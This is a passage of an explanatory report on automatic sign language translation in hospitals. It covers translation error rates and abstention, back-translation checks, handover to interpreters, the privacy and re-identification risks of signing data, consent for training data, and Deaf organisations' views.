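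With the interpreter, the patient reasoned coherently and denied having hallucinations, but his discharge papers still listed "unspecified psychosis". The conversation helped him because he could explain the words "hearing voices", which even a perfect transcript would have contained.

Uncertain diagnoses seem to be more common among deaf patients. In *Psychosis in the Deaf Population*, Sarwar, Hamoudeh and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which 38% of deaf inpatients with psychosis received the catch-all diagnosis "not otherwise specified", compared with 3% of hearing inpatients. The deaf group had only 13 patients, so 38% is about five people.

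Translation can also hide a patient's language difficulties. *I Know Hyena. Do you Know Hyena?*, a study of dementia assessments, found that when interpreters shortened and summarised what patients said, the patients' real language ability was hard to judge. An automatic sign language translator could routinely cause the same problem, because it is trained to write well-formed English and may do so even when the signing is disjointed.

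### How errors add up over a conversation

A system that translates 95% of messages correctly may seem good enough for a clinic. But if a patient sends 20 messages during a visit, the chance that all of them are right is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So there is a 64% chance of at least one error. Suppose the patient reads each translation and catches 60% of the errors. The share of messages with an uncaught error falls to 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%, and the chance of at least one during the visit is still:

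1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

Many errors are harmless. If only one in five could affect care, the chance of an uncaught, medically important error is about 8% per visit. To reduce the chance of any uncaught error from 33% to 1%, the system and the patient together would have to let through no more than one error per 2,000 messages or so.

These calculations assume that one wrong message makes the next no more or less likely to be wrong, but real errors often cluster. In the Spanish translations that Martos and colleagues tested, the machine and the professional translators each made clinically important errors in 10 of 148 passages. The machine's errors were spread over eight of the 34 instruction sheets and the professionals' over four. With so few errors, this difference could be due to chance, but the same error rate can affect twice as many patients when the errors are more spread out.

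Sign language translation errors probably cluster by patient, because accuracy varies so much between signers. Most patients would then face a risk below 33%, while a few would face a much higher one. If a patient's messages are translated correctly only 80% of the time and she catches 60% of the errors, the chance of at least one uncaught error in 20 messages is 81%.

### Refusing to translate when uncertain

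A system can hold back a translation when its confidence falls below a threshold, and ask the patient to repeat the message or call an interpreter. Engineers call this abstention and judge it by two numbers:

coverage = accepted messages / all messages

error rate among accepted messages = wrong accepted messages / accepted messages

The table shows an invented system that gets 20 of 200 messages wrong.

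| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong but accepted | Coverage | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20 | 100% | 10% |
| Moderate | 160 | 8 | 80% | 5% |
| Strict | 100 | 4 | 50% | 4% |

Moving from the moderate to the strict threshold rejects another 60 messages to stop four more errors. The system made the four remaining errors with high confidence, and no practical threshold would remove them. Average coverage can also hide differences between patients. A system that accepts 80% of messages overall might accept nearly all messages from most patients but reject most messages from someone with a tremor.

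Withholding low-confidence translations works only if confidence is lower when the translation is wrong. Hamidullah and colleagues tested this on the two translation models they had compared for dependence on the video. They counted a sentence as hallucinated if it contained any content word that the signing did not support. In pairs of one hallucinated and one clean sentence from the model trained with glosses, the hallucinated one had lower confidence 62% of the time for German weather forecasts and 65% for everyday Chinese sentences, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the researchers combined confidence and similar text-based scores with measures of how much each word depended on the video, they could identify the hallucinated sentence 90% and 87% of the time.

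For the model trained without glosses, confidence alone reached 93% and 95%, and the combination added only about one percentage point. A confidence score that works for one model may therefore not work for another.

The combined check has drawbacks for a clinic. The decoder must run three times for each sentence, which could slow a live conversation. Because the test counted unsupported content words, it gives little evidence on whether the check would catch a missing "not". The video-based score also sometimes rose when the researchers made the video worse. They describe the score as a way to rank risk, not as a probability that a sentence is right.

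The software could show which part of a doubtful translation is uncertain instead of hiding the translation, for example by writing "I last ate at 6 or 9 this morning". The nurse would then know what to ask. This is probably more useful than a general warning or a percentage. But it cannot reveal an omission, because there is no word on the screen to mark. Staff would also soon ignore the marks if they appeared in every other sentence.

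### Repeating the message back in sign

For a patient who reads little English, any check would have to be in ASL. The best evidence on translating a message back into its original language comes from written translation. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, showed 28 sentences from emergency discharge instructions, with Chinese versions from Google Translate, to 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. The doctors had to decide whether to give each translation to a patient.

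The researchers randomly assigned 35 doctors to see the Chinese translated back into English, and 30 to see a label from software that estimates translation quality. Bilingual doctors had already judged whether each translation was adequate and how much harm it could do. The table shows how many doctors made the right decision about five of the sentences.

| Instruction | Clinical risk of the translation | With back-translation | With quality label |
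|---|---|---|---|
| Which epilepsy drugs to take | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The quality software gave the epilepsy translation its lowest label, but a fifth of the doctors who saw that label would still have handed the translation to a patient. Of the nine translations with at least a moderate risk, the software labelled two as consistent with the original.

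Only the quality labels improved the doctors' overall score, which combined correct decisions with confidence in them. Doctors who saw back-translations were worse at recognising good translations, probably because the second translation added errors of its own. This drawback is acceptable when a patient is answering a question about allergies, since a false alarm only means signing the answer again. Mehandru and colleagues deliberately included many error-prone sentences, and the doctors were answering a survey, so the percentages do not apply directly to a clinic.

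Signing a message back can fail in ways that written back-translation does not. An avatar with a poorly animated face, for example, could omit the same headshake that the translator missed. The system can also make the same mistake in both directions. If it has wrongly learned that the sign for "dizzy" means "drunk", it will write "I feel drunk" and then sign "dizzy" back. The patient will see her own sign and approve the incorrect English. Replaying her recorded movements would not help either, because they would show her only what she signed, not how the software translated it.

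### Fixed phrases, records and handover

Fixed phrases, such as BabelDr's signed questions, avoid some of these problems. An emergency department could keep signed videos of perhaps 30 questions, such as "Are you having trouble breathing?" The patient could answer by nodding or tapping a picture, which would avoid sign-recognition errors.

The phrases, like the small vocabularies of the hospital recognisers, do not cover everything a patient or clinician may need to say. A patient's nod can also mislead staff. *Emergency department patient‐centred care perspectives from deaf and hard‐of‐hearing patients* reports that some hard-of-hearing patients stopped asking staff to repeat themselves because they felt that staff had the authority. A signer who feels the same way may nod at a question she did not understand.

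Keeping a record of each conversation helps a hospital find errors later. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* notes that clinicians often turn informally to tools such as Google Translate, which hospitals cannot audit. A useful record would include the English text, the confidence scores, the software version and whether the patient confirmed the message. It would also need a recording of the signing, since a reviewer could not tell from the English alone that the system had misread a signed "9" as "6". Storing that recording creates a privacy risk, and reviewing records later does not protect the first patient harmed by an error.

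Machine translations also need a label in medical notes. If a nurse copies "no drug allergies" from a phone translation into the patient's chart without naming the source, staff on the next shift will probably treat it as confirmed.

Handing over to a qualified interpreter is the most important safeguard, because the others mainly detect problems that someone must then resolve. The software could prompt a handover when the patient rejects a translation twice, when its confidence in a translation stays low or when anyone asks for an interpreter. Staff should bring in an interpreter without waiting for a prompt when the conversation involves consent, a new diagnosis or a change of medicine.

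Staff should call an interpreter first and use the software while they wait. If the interpreter needs an hour to arrive and staff call only after struggling with the software for 20 minutes, the patient waits 80 minutes. When the interpreter arrives, staff should repeat the important questions instead of handing over the transcript as a finished history. A handover button only helps if the hospital has an interpreter to call.

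### Interpreters, video links and written notes

A fair comparison has to include the errors people make. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* summarises a study of 57 recorded emergency visits by Spanish-speaking families. Of the errors that professional interpreters made, 12% were clinically significant, compared with 22% for untrained interpreters and 20% when nobody interpreted. For professionals with more than 100 hours of training, the figure was 2%.

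These figures are shares of errors, not of sentences, so they can't be compared with a system's 95% accuracy. They also depend on who judges the errors. In *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, raters considered about half of all errors important. Still, the results suggest that interpreter training matters a great deal, and that a relative may be little better than no interpreter.

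Interpreters can also notice when they have not understood. The second patient Anglemyer and Crespi describe was a 30-year-old Deaf man diagnosed with schizophrenia. His interpreter had trouble following his rapid signing and asked him several times to slow down, whereas a translation system might have produced a fluent guess.

The same case shows the danger of written notes. Before the interpreter arrived, the man answered questions on paper, and his replies suggested bizarre delusions. In ASL he answered logically, although he still believed that aliens had abducted him as a child. His diagnosis changed to delusional disorder. A deaf student in Ghana, interviewed for *In search of universal health coverage*, said that doctors reading the student's notes "are just guessing". Good translation software could plausibly work better than paper for patients who sign well and write with difficulty,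 but this needs to be tested directly.

Video remote interpreting puts a human interpreter on a screen, often within minutes. Kushalnagar, Paludneviciene and Kushalnagar (2019), in *Video Remote Interpreting Technology in Health Care*, surveyed 555 deaf Americans who had used it in the previous year, and only 41% rated its quality satisfactory. The picture can freeze, and the tablet usually faces the patient, so the interpreter cannot see the clinician's gestures. The answers date from 2016 to 2018, so connections may have improved since.

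Remote interpreting is especially hard in emergency departments. In News 12 Westchester's *Deaf community advocates raise concerns about virtual interpreters in healthcare* (2026), Sean Gerlis, a Deaf advocate, recalls that while he was in pain, staff talked over one another and the interpreter could not tell who was speaking. *Video Relay Interpretation and Overcoming Barriers in Health Care for Deaf Users* reports that the service is considered inappropriate for critical or stressful situations.

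Video interpreting can still be the best option available. *Top 5 Benefits of our Video Interpreting Services for the NHS* (Bird, 2023) describes how a video interpreter helped a Deaf patient consent to an emergency procedure at 11pm, when finding someone to come in person would have taken at least an hour. The article promotes the service, but its example is good because current software could not safely have done the same job. Also, when the video freezes, everyone can see that communication has stopped, whereas a wrong translation can go unnoticed. A hospital with a working video link should therefore choose it over translation software for anything important.

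### Limited use in an emergency

The argument for allowing translation software in an emergency is that waiting for an interpreter can harm the patient. A participant in *Ableism, Human Rights, and the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study from New Zealand, gave a second-hand account of a friend who went three hours without pain relief while staff waited for an interpreter. Written notes did not work for her. Even a rough translation of a message such as "severe pain, right side, since this morning" could have helped staff examine and treat her sooner.

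Machine translation can also be good enough in some languages. In the test by Martos and colleagues, 7% of machine-translated Spanish passages contained a clinically important error, the same share as for professional translators. The hospital had chosen a conventional translation program over a large language model, so newer systems may do better. ASL has far more training data than most sign languages, and the most capable ASL translation systems are improving quickly.

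But in the same test, clinically important errors appeared in 52% of the machine's Chinese passages, compared with 20% of the professionals', and in 92% of its Somali passages, compared with 13%. A hospital that had checked only the Spanish translations would not have known about these errors. Likewise, good results in ASL would show little about how well a system handles a sign language with fewer users, or the signing of an ASL user who is seriously ill. A seriously ill patient would also have difficulty checking the English translation.

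The other serious objection is that a temporary measure can become permanent. Kushalnagar and colleagues describe how quickly American providers adopted video interpreting as a first choice. Cost was one attraction, since a clinic may have to pay an in-person interpreter for two hours to cover a 20-minute appointment. Software that costs nothing per conversation would be even more tempting, and a manager could cite it as a reason not to have an interpreter on call.

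On balance, the argument for limited use of sign language recognition is stronger when staff have already called an interpreter and tried a video link, and have no other way to communicate with the patient. They could then order an electrocardiogram if the translation suggests chest pain, but they should not cancel one on the basis of a translation that reads "No chest pain."

Even an alarming answer can be unsafe to act on if the treatment is risky. Doctors deciding whether to give a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke need to know when the symptoms began and whether the patient takes blood thinners, and a mistake about either could contribute to a fatal bleed. Staff would need to establish those two facts through a relative who saw the symptoms start, a medication record or a video interpreter.

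## Privacy of signing data

Recordings of patients signing usually show their faces, and may also contain their symptoms, medicines and relatives' names. Yet a hospital needs a recording of the patient's hands to find out why software made an error, such as reading a signed "9" as a "6".

A written message is easier to make anonymous than a signed one. If a patient types "I have had HIV since 2019", a hospital can delete her name and keep the sentence. If she signs it, the sentence is made of her own movements. *Pose-Based Sign Language Appearance Transfer* (Moryossef, Sant and Jiang, 2024) points out that appearance, rhythm, movement and choice of signs all carry identifying information, so removing every trace of the signer would also remove the message.

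Rust, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Privacy-Aware Sign Language Translation at Scale*, warn that people who show their faces while discussing sensitive subjects risk discrimination at work or by insurers. Signing communities are often small, so an interpreter or technician who sees a recording may know the patient.

Blurring the face is the usual way to hide identity in ordinary video, but in signing it also removes grammatical information. It hides the raised eyebrows that mark "if I climb stairs" as a condition, as well as the mouth shapes that distinguish some signs with similar hand movements. A headshake may still be visible because the blur moves with the head.

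### Identifying people from movement

A video can reveal who is signing even if it doesn't show the person's face. *Machine Learning of Motion Statistics Reveals the Kinematic Signature of the Identity* (Bigand, Prigent and colleagues, 2021) used recordings of six deaf native signers of French Sign Language describing pictures. Ten cameras had tracked markers on the head, trunk, arms and hands, but the recordings did not capture facial expressions or individual fingers.

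The researchers took 24 five-second clips from each person, each about a different picture. For every clip, they calculated statistics such as how widely each point moved, how much its speed varied and how closely pairs of points moved together. They trained a classifier on 23 clips per signer and tested whether it could identify the signers in the remaining clips. They repeated this until every clip had been tested, then reran the experiment after removing differences between the signers' bodies from the data.

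| Differences removed | Clips matched to the right signer |
|---|---|
| None | 95.1% |
| Overall size | 95.1% |
| Size and body proportions | 93.8% |
| Size, proportions and average posture | 86.8% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 16.7%. Sign recognisers commonly divide landmark coordinates by shoulder width, but this mainly corrects for size, so it probably does very little to hide the signer's identity.

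Six people is a small group, and the laboratory system measured positions 250 times a second, far more precisely than a phone. The rates are also probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the number of statistical components that gave the best accuracy on these same clips. But a choice between six people can be realistic in a hospital, where someone with access to the appointment list might know that only six deaf patients came in that week.

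People can also identify signers by their movements. In *Person Identification Based on Sign Language Motion*, deaf participants watched moving dots that represented four signers and identified the ones they knew.

Moryossef and colleagues found the same problem with landmarks estimated from video. Using a collection of single Turkish signs, they trained a classifier to identify the signer instead of the sign. It was right 80.2% of the time, compared with 3.2% (about 1 in 31) for random guessing. Each clip shows one sign, but a consultation contains hundreds, and an attacker could combine the classifier's guesses across them. If the wrong guesses were spread over many people, the correct signer would soon be the most frequent guess.

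Evidence from larger groups comes from outside sign language. *MoSign* (2026) includes a test in which software identified virtual-reality users from their movements 88.4% of the time among 1,000 people. Masking the movements reduced this to 3.4%, still 34 times the rate expected from guessing. Signing can't be masked as heavily, because a small change to a movement can change a word.

All these experiments assume that the attacker already has labelled recordings of the person. These are much harder to get for a patient who has never appeared on video than for somebody who posts in ASL every week.

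### What landmarks protect

Google DeepMind describes SL2T's use of landmarks as a privacy measure. It offers some protection, because anyone who intercepted the coordinates of these body points would not see the patient's face, hospital gown or room. Android Central's *Gboard could have a huge accessibility feature on the way* reports that an unreleased version of Gboard carried a notice that Google would delete the body points after translating them.

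However, the coordinates are not anonymous, because they preserve the movements that identified people in the experiments above. They also include hundreds of points on the face. Rust and colleagues argue that enough accurate points amount to a scan of facial geometry, which is a biometric identifier under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. *SignDATA*, which offers landmarks as an output for researchers, cautions that they do not guarantee privacy.

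Landmarks can also contain health information that the patient never signed. Liang and colleagues looked for early dementia using only the paths of the wrists, and a tremor would show in the same data.

With SL2T, Google's server generates the English sentence, so it handles "I have had HIV since 2019" in plain text regardless of what the landmarks conceal. An online service can usually also link a request to a device or account. The patient's privacy therefore depends much more on what Google deletes, and how soon, than on whether anyone could recognise her from the coordinates.

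Running the whole translator on the phone would avoid this. According to Slator's *Google Invites Feedback for SignGemma, a New AI Sign Language Translation Model*, Google announced a model in 2025 designed to run on the device. It is difficult to fit a good translator within a phone's memory and battery limits.

Developers can also send or process fewer points. Georg and colleagues found that fingerspelling recognition loses little accuracy without the face, so a hospital kiosk that only reads spelled surnames could reasonably leave out the facial points. A system that translates sentences would lose the signer's eyebrow movements if it did the same.

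### Changing or hiding the signer

Moryossef and colleagues tried to disguise the landmarks themselves. Their method takes the signer's position in the first frame of a clip, subtracts it from every frame and adds the first-frame position of somebody else:

new position = original position − signer's first frame + other person's first frame

This changes the proportions of the body and face but keeps the hands and all the movement unchanged, so it can only partly hide the signer.

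| Landmarks | Signer identified | Best sign recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.2% | 81.0% |
| Changed to an average body | 65.3% | 66.5% |
| Changed to other people's bodies | 52.2% | 76.8% |

The last row is the better compromise. Recognition accuracy fell by about four percentage points, although the system had to combine its predictions for ten different bodies to keep the loss that small. The classifier still identified the correct signer more than half the time, using features that a network had learned for recognising signs. A network trained from the start to identify people might do better.

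Later methods alter the movement as well. *SG-DiT* (2026) trains a generator against a second network that tries to identify the signer. Its data came from 22 signers, with only three in the test set, too few to show that the method would protect patients generally. Testers also have to allow for attackers who adapt. *MIRAGE* (2026), on anonymising body movement in general, distinguishes attackers who reuse an existing identification model from those who retrain one on anonymised data. If the anonymising software is public, a hospital should assume that attackers will retrain.

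For video that people will watch, developers can replace the signer with an invented person who makes the same movements. *AnonySIGN* (2021), an early attempt, rejected greyscale and cartoon-animal filters because they make signing harder to understand without fully hiding the signer. In *DiffSLVA*, Xia and Neidle (2023) used image-generating models to avoid the precise body tracking that earlier methods needed. A replacement that faithfully copies the original movement protects identity no better than landmarks do, but altering the movement may change the meaning. Rust and colleagues cite research in which signers struggled to understand anonymised signing.

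This could be useful for a teaching video based on a real consultation. It has little purpose during the consultation, because the doctor can already see the patient.

Blurring is the best-measured method, though the measurements concern the people in training videos rather than patients. Rust and colleagues trained a translator on more than 70 hours of ASL news from a single presenter. The network first learned from video without captions, then learned to translate. They tested all four versions of the translator on videos with the face visible.

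| Faces in first stage | Faces in second stage | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 28.8 |
| Visible | Blurred | 28.1 |
| Blurred | Visible | 28.2 |
| Blurred | Blurred | 27.5 |

The loss of 1.3 BLEU points looks small, and it supports the researchers' proposal of training first on large amounts of blurred video and then on a smaller set with visible faces and explicit consent. Facial grammar may still be important, because a missing "not" barely lowers a BLEU score and the translation model may have made little use of the face even when it was visible. The researchers did not examine which meanings the translations lost, and they advise against relying on blurring in sensitive or high-stakes applications.

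The options compare as follows.

| Option | What it protects | What remains exposed | Measured loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating on the phone | Video, landmarks and text, from the company's server | Anything saved on a lost or shared phone | No direct comparison |
| Sending landmarks and discarding video | The picture of the patient and the room | Movement, face shape and the translated text | 63% to 59% for single signs, but with different model designs |
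| Changing the body in the landmarks | Some of the signer's proportions | Movement and hand shape | 81.0% to 76.8% for single signs |
| Replacing the person in a video | The face, from viewers | Movement and choice of signs | No comparable figure |
| Blurring training videos | The faces of people in the data | Body, clothing and movement | 28.8 to 27.5 BLEU, one signer |

### The people in the training data

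Recorded signers take a privacy risk so that a system can work for others, and researchers differ greatly in what they ask of signers. Rust and colleagues obtained the news videos through a licence agreement with the presenter. Georg and colleagues recruited signers directly and left their faces unblurred in the dataset.

The chip company NVIDIA runs an ASL dictionary project, mainly to help hearing families sign with their deaf children. Under its terms, contributors grant NVIDIA a perpetual, worldwide right to use their videos, including in marketing, and agree to public distribution. If contributors do not state their age, gender and race or ethnicity, the project estimates them. The terms do not mention payment.

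Contributors can ask NVIDIA to remove their videos if they have kept their ID number, but the company cannot remove anything from versions it has already distributed. The terms also include an arbitration clause, which contributors can reject only by post within 30 days. These terms are a lot to absorb in a second language, so consent for a project like this needs a full explanation in ASL.

Developers build much larger collections from web videos, whose signers were not asked about AI. *SignVerse-2M* (2026) contains landmarks from about two million clips in more than 55 sign languages. Its developers do not redistribute the videos, and they list identifying signers as an unintended use. They label each clip with the ID of its source video, which makes it easy to exclude a video on request. However, the landmarks provide almost no anonymity, because anyone can use the same ID to find the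 original video while it remains online and see the signer's face.

Researchers disagree about whether such collections are acceptable. *MultimodalHugs* (2025), which introduced software for sign language research, opposes using data without the express permission of the people shown. Rust and colleagues accept public videos without individual consent if the faces are blurred. The stricter position is easier to defend for health care, because a person who posted a video about her cancer treatment for other Deaf people has not agreed to its use in training a commercial product. However, it would rule out much of the data that has improved translation.

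Google DeepMind's announcement of SL2T does not state how much of the training data came from the web, what the signers agreed to or whether they were paid. A hospital considering the model could ask about all three.

Withdrawal of consent is hardest to honour after a model has been trained. Deleting a clip from the dataset does not undo its effect on the model, and retraining a large model for one person is expensive. Consent forms should therefore give a date after which withdrawal can only stop future use of the data.

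### Storage and reuse in a hospital

Permission to translate a patient's signing during care should not include permission to train a model on the video, because a patient who needs help urgently cannot easily refuse. Staff could ask her later, in her sign language, whether the video may be used for training, and make clear that refusing will not affect her treatment.

Legal protection also depends on who provides the device or app. HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, generally does not cover an app that a patient chooses for herself. If the hospital supplies a tablet and the software company processes health information on its behalf, the company normally has to sign a contract that limits what it may do with the data. That contract should cover landmarks, translated text, logs and backups as well as video, and set a deletion date for each.

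Removing the video may not be enough to take the data outside HIPAA. One route requires a hospital to remove listed identifiers, including full-face photographs and biometric identifiers. The list gives fingerprints and voiceprints as examples of biometrics but does not mention signing style. Given Bigand and colleagues' results, a hospital would be unwise to assume that landmark data meets this requirement. In the other route, an expert assesses whether the risk of identification is very small. This suits signing data better because the expert can test whether signers can be identified from it.

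The Illinois act may protect patients less than Rust and colleagues imply, since it excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives health data special protection, and the data remains personal data as long as someone could reasonably link it back to the patient.

Written records need the same care as video. *Approaches to the Anonymisation of Sign Language Corpora* (Isard, 2020) describes methods for anonymising both recordings and their annotations. If a hospital blurred a patient's face but left "my sister Anna has schizophrenia" in the transcript, it would still expose both the patient and her sister. The hospital would need to remove that line and also cut the part of the video where the patient fingerspelled her sister's name.

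Deleting all the data immediately would make translation errors harder to investigate. If the tracker misplaced a finger, the stored landmarks would contain the same mistake, and only the video could show what the patient had signed. As a compromise, the hospital could keep the video in its own protected records for a short, fixed period, while the software company receives only landmarks and deletes them after translation. If nobody reports a problem during that period, the hospital would then delete the video.

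## What Deaf people and their organisations ask for

Most signers surveyed want automatic sign language translation to exist, but many attach conditions, and respondents disagree sharply about using it in medicine. The two main surveys are small, and both closed before Google released sign-to-text in August 2026, so respondents were mostly judging a tool they had never tried.

### A split over medical use

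Tran, Ladner and Bragg (2023) surveyed 32 deaf and hard-of-hearing people in the United States for *U.S. Deaf Community Perspectives on Automatic Sign Language Translation*. They recruited participants through email lists and social media and asked every question in both written English and ASL. They checked that participants could sign by having them identify ten handshapes and answer a short quiz in ASL. No participant was older than 60, so the survey leaves out the age group that uses hospitals most.

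Participants rated how willing they were to use automatic translation in various settings, on a scale from 1 to 5. Visiting a business had the highest average rating, followed by self-service kiosks and informal educational activities. Mental health care, education settings and formal personal events had the lowest.

For medical settings, most people chose either 1 or 5. The standard deviation was 1.75, compared with about 2 for an even split between the two extremes. An average would fall near the middle of the scale, far from most people's answers.

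Medical settings were also where participants had most often wanted an interpreter and been unable to get one. This may explain the split, since someone who imagines an appointment with no interpreter might answer 5, while someone who imagines software replacing an interpreter might answer 1. A later survey could test this by asking the question twice, first supposing that an interpreter is ten minutes away and then that none is available until the next day.

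Participants seemed to hold software to much the same standard as human interpreters. They rated the importance of accuracy in medical settings at 4.9 out of 5 for software and 5.0 for interpreters. For self-service kiosks, both ratings were 3.6.

Of the 32 participants, 29 thought automatic translation could make services available in more places or at the last minute, but 28 worried that it might weaken their legal right to other support. At least 25 therefore held both views.

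Tran and colleagues report that participants who already knew about automatic translation chose an average of 32.7 of the 41 listed concerns, compared with 26.6 for those who did not. Unless the paper has these averages the wrong way round, they conflict with its suggestion that educating people about the technology may reduce their concerns.

### Support with conditions

In *Nothing about us without us*, Atwell, Bragg and colleagues (2025) also sought views from outside the United States. They contacted more than 120 people and organisations in 35 countries and offered their survey in ten written languages, but only 42 people completed it between June 2024 and May 2025. The table shows their answers on whether sign language technologies should be developed.

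| | Yes | No | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf (21 people) | 13 | 1 | 7 |
| Hard of hearing (12) | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing (9) | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Many respondents who answered "other" gave conditions. One would say yes if Deaf researchers took part at each step, and another thought the technology was coming anyway and cared who would lead it.

Among the Deaf respondents, 81% were concerned about hearing people making money from the technology and 71% about how few deaf people were leading or contributing to it. Fewer (52%) chose system performance from the same list, although accuracy was the most common worry when people described their experiences in their own words. Improving accuracy alone would not address the two concerns chosen most often from the list.

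The study gives no separate figures for medical settings, but some respondents discussed them. One had a friend with cancer who was expected to follow a video interpreter while in extreme pain. The same respondent said that automatic captions, despite their errors, had changed their life, and expected machine signing to have a similar effect. Another liked video interpreting at the doctor's because booking someone in person can delay the appointment. A third complained that interpreters were often unavailable and could charge exorbitant fees.

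The survey had no signed version, which may have kept out people who find written language difficult. The four researchers acknowledge that they are all hearing. They suggest that people who see deafness as a disability are more open to the technology than those who see it as a cultural identity, but only two respondents in their tables described deafness purely as a disability.

Northeastern University's *Survey finds skepticism of sign language tech among Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing community* covered the same survey in March 2026, so it is not a second sample. It adds that respondents with limited access to interpreting tended to be more optimistic, which fits the possible explanation for the split in the American survey. The university also interviewed Rachel Berman-Kobylarz, a Deaf lecturer who had not worked on the study. She uses automatic captions in everyday situations but wants human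 interpreters in medical and legal ones.

The American #DeafSafeAI study has no percentages to compare with these. It was a qualitative study by an advisory group led by two interpreting organisations, according to the Interpreting SAFE AI Task Force's *Sign Language Interpreting Leaders Chart a Path for Ethical AI*. In 3Play Media's *Advocating for #DeafSafeAI Regulations* (2024), group members say they analysed discussions from three webinars, which do not represent the whole signing community. They had wanted to run their own survey in ASL but ran out of time.

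Webinar participants wanted each deaf person to be able to accept or refuse a system, and Deaf organisations to influence whether a service adopts it. These demands can conflict. If a Deaf organisation persuaded a hospital to reject the system, a patient who wanted to use it at 3am might have only pen and paper.

### What the organisations have said

The World Federation of the Deaf has no formal position yet on software that reads signing. Its president, Joseph Murray, told Gallaudet University in April 2026 that developing formal positions on AI was the top priority. The federation had already held workshops on the subject with national Deaf leaders from 50 countries. At its 2025 conference, the federation gave participants a checklist for judging sign language AI projects, with questions about who owns the data and how well a system works in practice.

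The federation's closest statement, written with the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters (WASLI), concerns signing avatars. WFD and WASLI (2018) accept avatars for fixed, pre-recorded customer information, such as where to check in at a hotel, if deaf people have advised on the signing. They object to using avatars for live or complex information, or for information that is very important to deaf people's lives. By that standard, a hospital could use an avatar to direct patients to the X-ray department but not to explain a biopsy result. The statement covers only the hospital's side of the conversation, since an avatar does not interpret what the patient signs.

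The European Union of the Deaf has published much more detailed demands. Venade (2025), in *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, sets out an ethical framework and a declaration of 11 principles for the organisation. The declaration lists medical appointments and emergency services among the situations where human interpreting "remains vital". It also calls for:

- a free choice between several good options, with no AI imposed in place of a human interpreter
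- clear notice when content comes from AI
- testing by deaf people who reflect the community's diversity
- consent to data use that a signer can withdraw
- complaints procedures in the national sign language

One of the declaration's data rules is against training on recordings of interpreters, including those on television news. This would exclude the German weather forecasts that many researchers use and the largest British collection of signing. There is good reason for the rule, since interpreters sign differently from patients, but developers who followed it would start with much less data.

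Signly, a company whose technology is meant to assist human sign language translators, funded Venade's work through a fellowship. The company could benefit from rules that keep human translators involved, though this does not make the principles wrong.

The British Deaf Association (2025) is neither for nor against AI in BSL in principle, and its discussion paper is largely a list of questions for the government and developers. The association thinks AI could greatly increase the number of websites available in BSL, and people can check those translations before publishing them. It is much more worried about live use in health care and warns that errors there could be life-threatening.

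Several of the association's questions apply to medical consultations. Interpreters are trained to ask for clarification, and one deaf contributor wanted to know whether an AI interpreter could answer questions. Another thought AI might protect confidentiality in new ways. A patient who knows the local interpreter might prefer a machine when discussing a sexually transmitted infection. The association also asks whether a system could read the grammar of someone with a facial difference. The same question applies to a patient whose face is partly paralysed after a stroke.

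In *Presentation to the Language Access Advisory Board*, Shaul (2024) told a Colorado state board that systems should meet four principles: user autonomy, improved safety and wellbeing, openness about quality, and company accountability for errors and harm. Jeff Shaul is Deaf and co-founded GoSign.AI, a Deaf-owned company that collects signing data to train AI. He is also a member of the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology, which grew out of the #DeafSafeAI advisory group.

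Shaul doubts that situations can be sorted neatly into low-risk and high-risk. He gives the example of a restaurant order, which could become an emergency if an automatic interpreter fails to convey a peanut allergy. The same problem applies to Google's "low-stakes" limit on sign-to-text.

The organisations therefore differ on how far to welcome the technology, but neither they nor the interpreters' own bodies propose it as a replacement for interpreters in medical care. The European Forum of Sign Language Interpreters, efsli (2025), wants a legal guarantee of a human interpreter for essential services such as health care. Interpreters have jobs at stake, so their view carries less weight by itself than the same demand from Deaf organisations. *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language* (Dalton-Reedy, 2026) reports that the chair of New Zealand's national sign language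 board sees a very high risk in health care and the courts.

### Are hospitals replacing interpreters?

The case for using the tools now is that many patients have no interpreter for them to replace. A qualified interpreter would be better, but that does not help a patient who would otherwise rely on her 12-year-old son. One respondent to the global survey said that the technology offers independence and critical support when no human interpreter is available. Deaf people are also among its developers, including Shaul and the Google employee who conceived sign-to-text.

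Opponents reply that the tools will change what hospitals provide. Another respondent expected hearing people to become less willing to meet deaf people's language needs, "thinking (wrongly) 'there's an app for that.'"

*BSL Is Not for Sale* (Hickman, Hagerty and Powell, 2025), a report from a University of Cambridge research centre, describes how a public body that buys AI to cover a shortage of interpreters could make the shortage worse. The body would book fewer interpreters, and some would leave public-sector work because they could no longer earn enough from it. Fewer interpreters would then be available when the software failed in a difficult conversation, and managers would take the shortage as a reason to buy more software.

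The cycle is plausible but remains a prediction. Hickman and colleagues give no example of a hospital where it has happened, and there appears to be no published case of a hospital cutting interpreting because of sign recognition software. This is only weak evidence that hospitals won't do so, because few have had a tool good enough to make them consider it.

Video remote interpreting is the closest precedent. Star Grieser, who heads the American Registry of Interpreters for the Deaf, told 3Play Media that hospitals had adopted it widely without input or oversight from the Deaf community, and that it had been extremely harmful. The British interpreters' union, NUBSLI, reports a similar trend in *Who owns our access?* (2026), objecting that public services increasingly buy BSL interpreting through large agencies and move it onto remote platforms.

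These examples show that health services can replace one form of access with a cheaper or more convenient one before Deaf people have agreed to it. They don't show a machine replacing a human, because video interpreting still uses a human interpreter. Video interpreting has also helped some patients get an appointment sooner, so a change that harms one patient may help another.

There are other ways to deal with a shortage of interpreters. Cregor reports that the Jewish Deaf Association in London is training its own BSL-using staff to interpret at hospital appointments. Hickman and colleagues report that poor booking systems and low public-sector rates leave some British interpreters short of work while patients go without interpreters.

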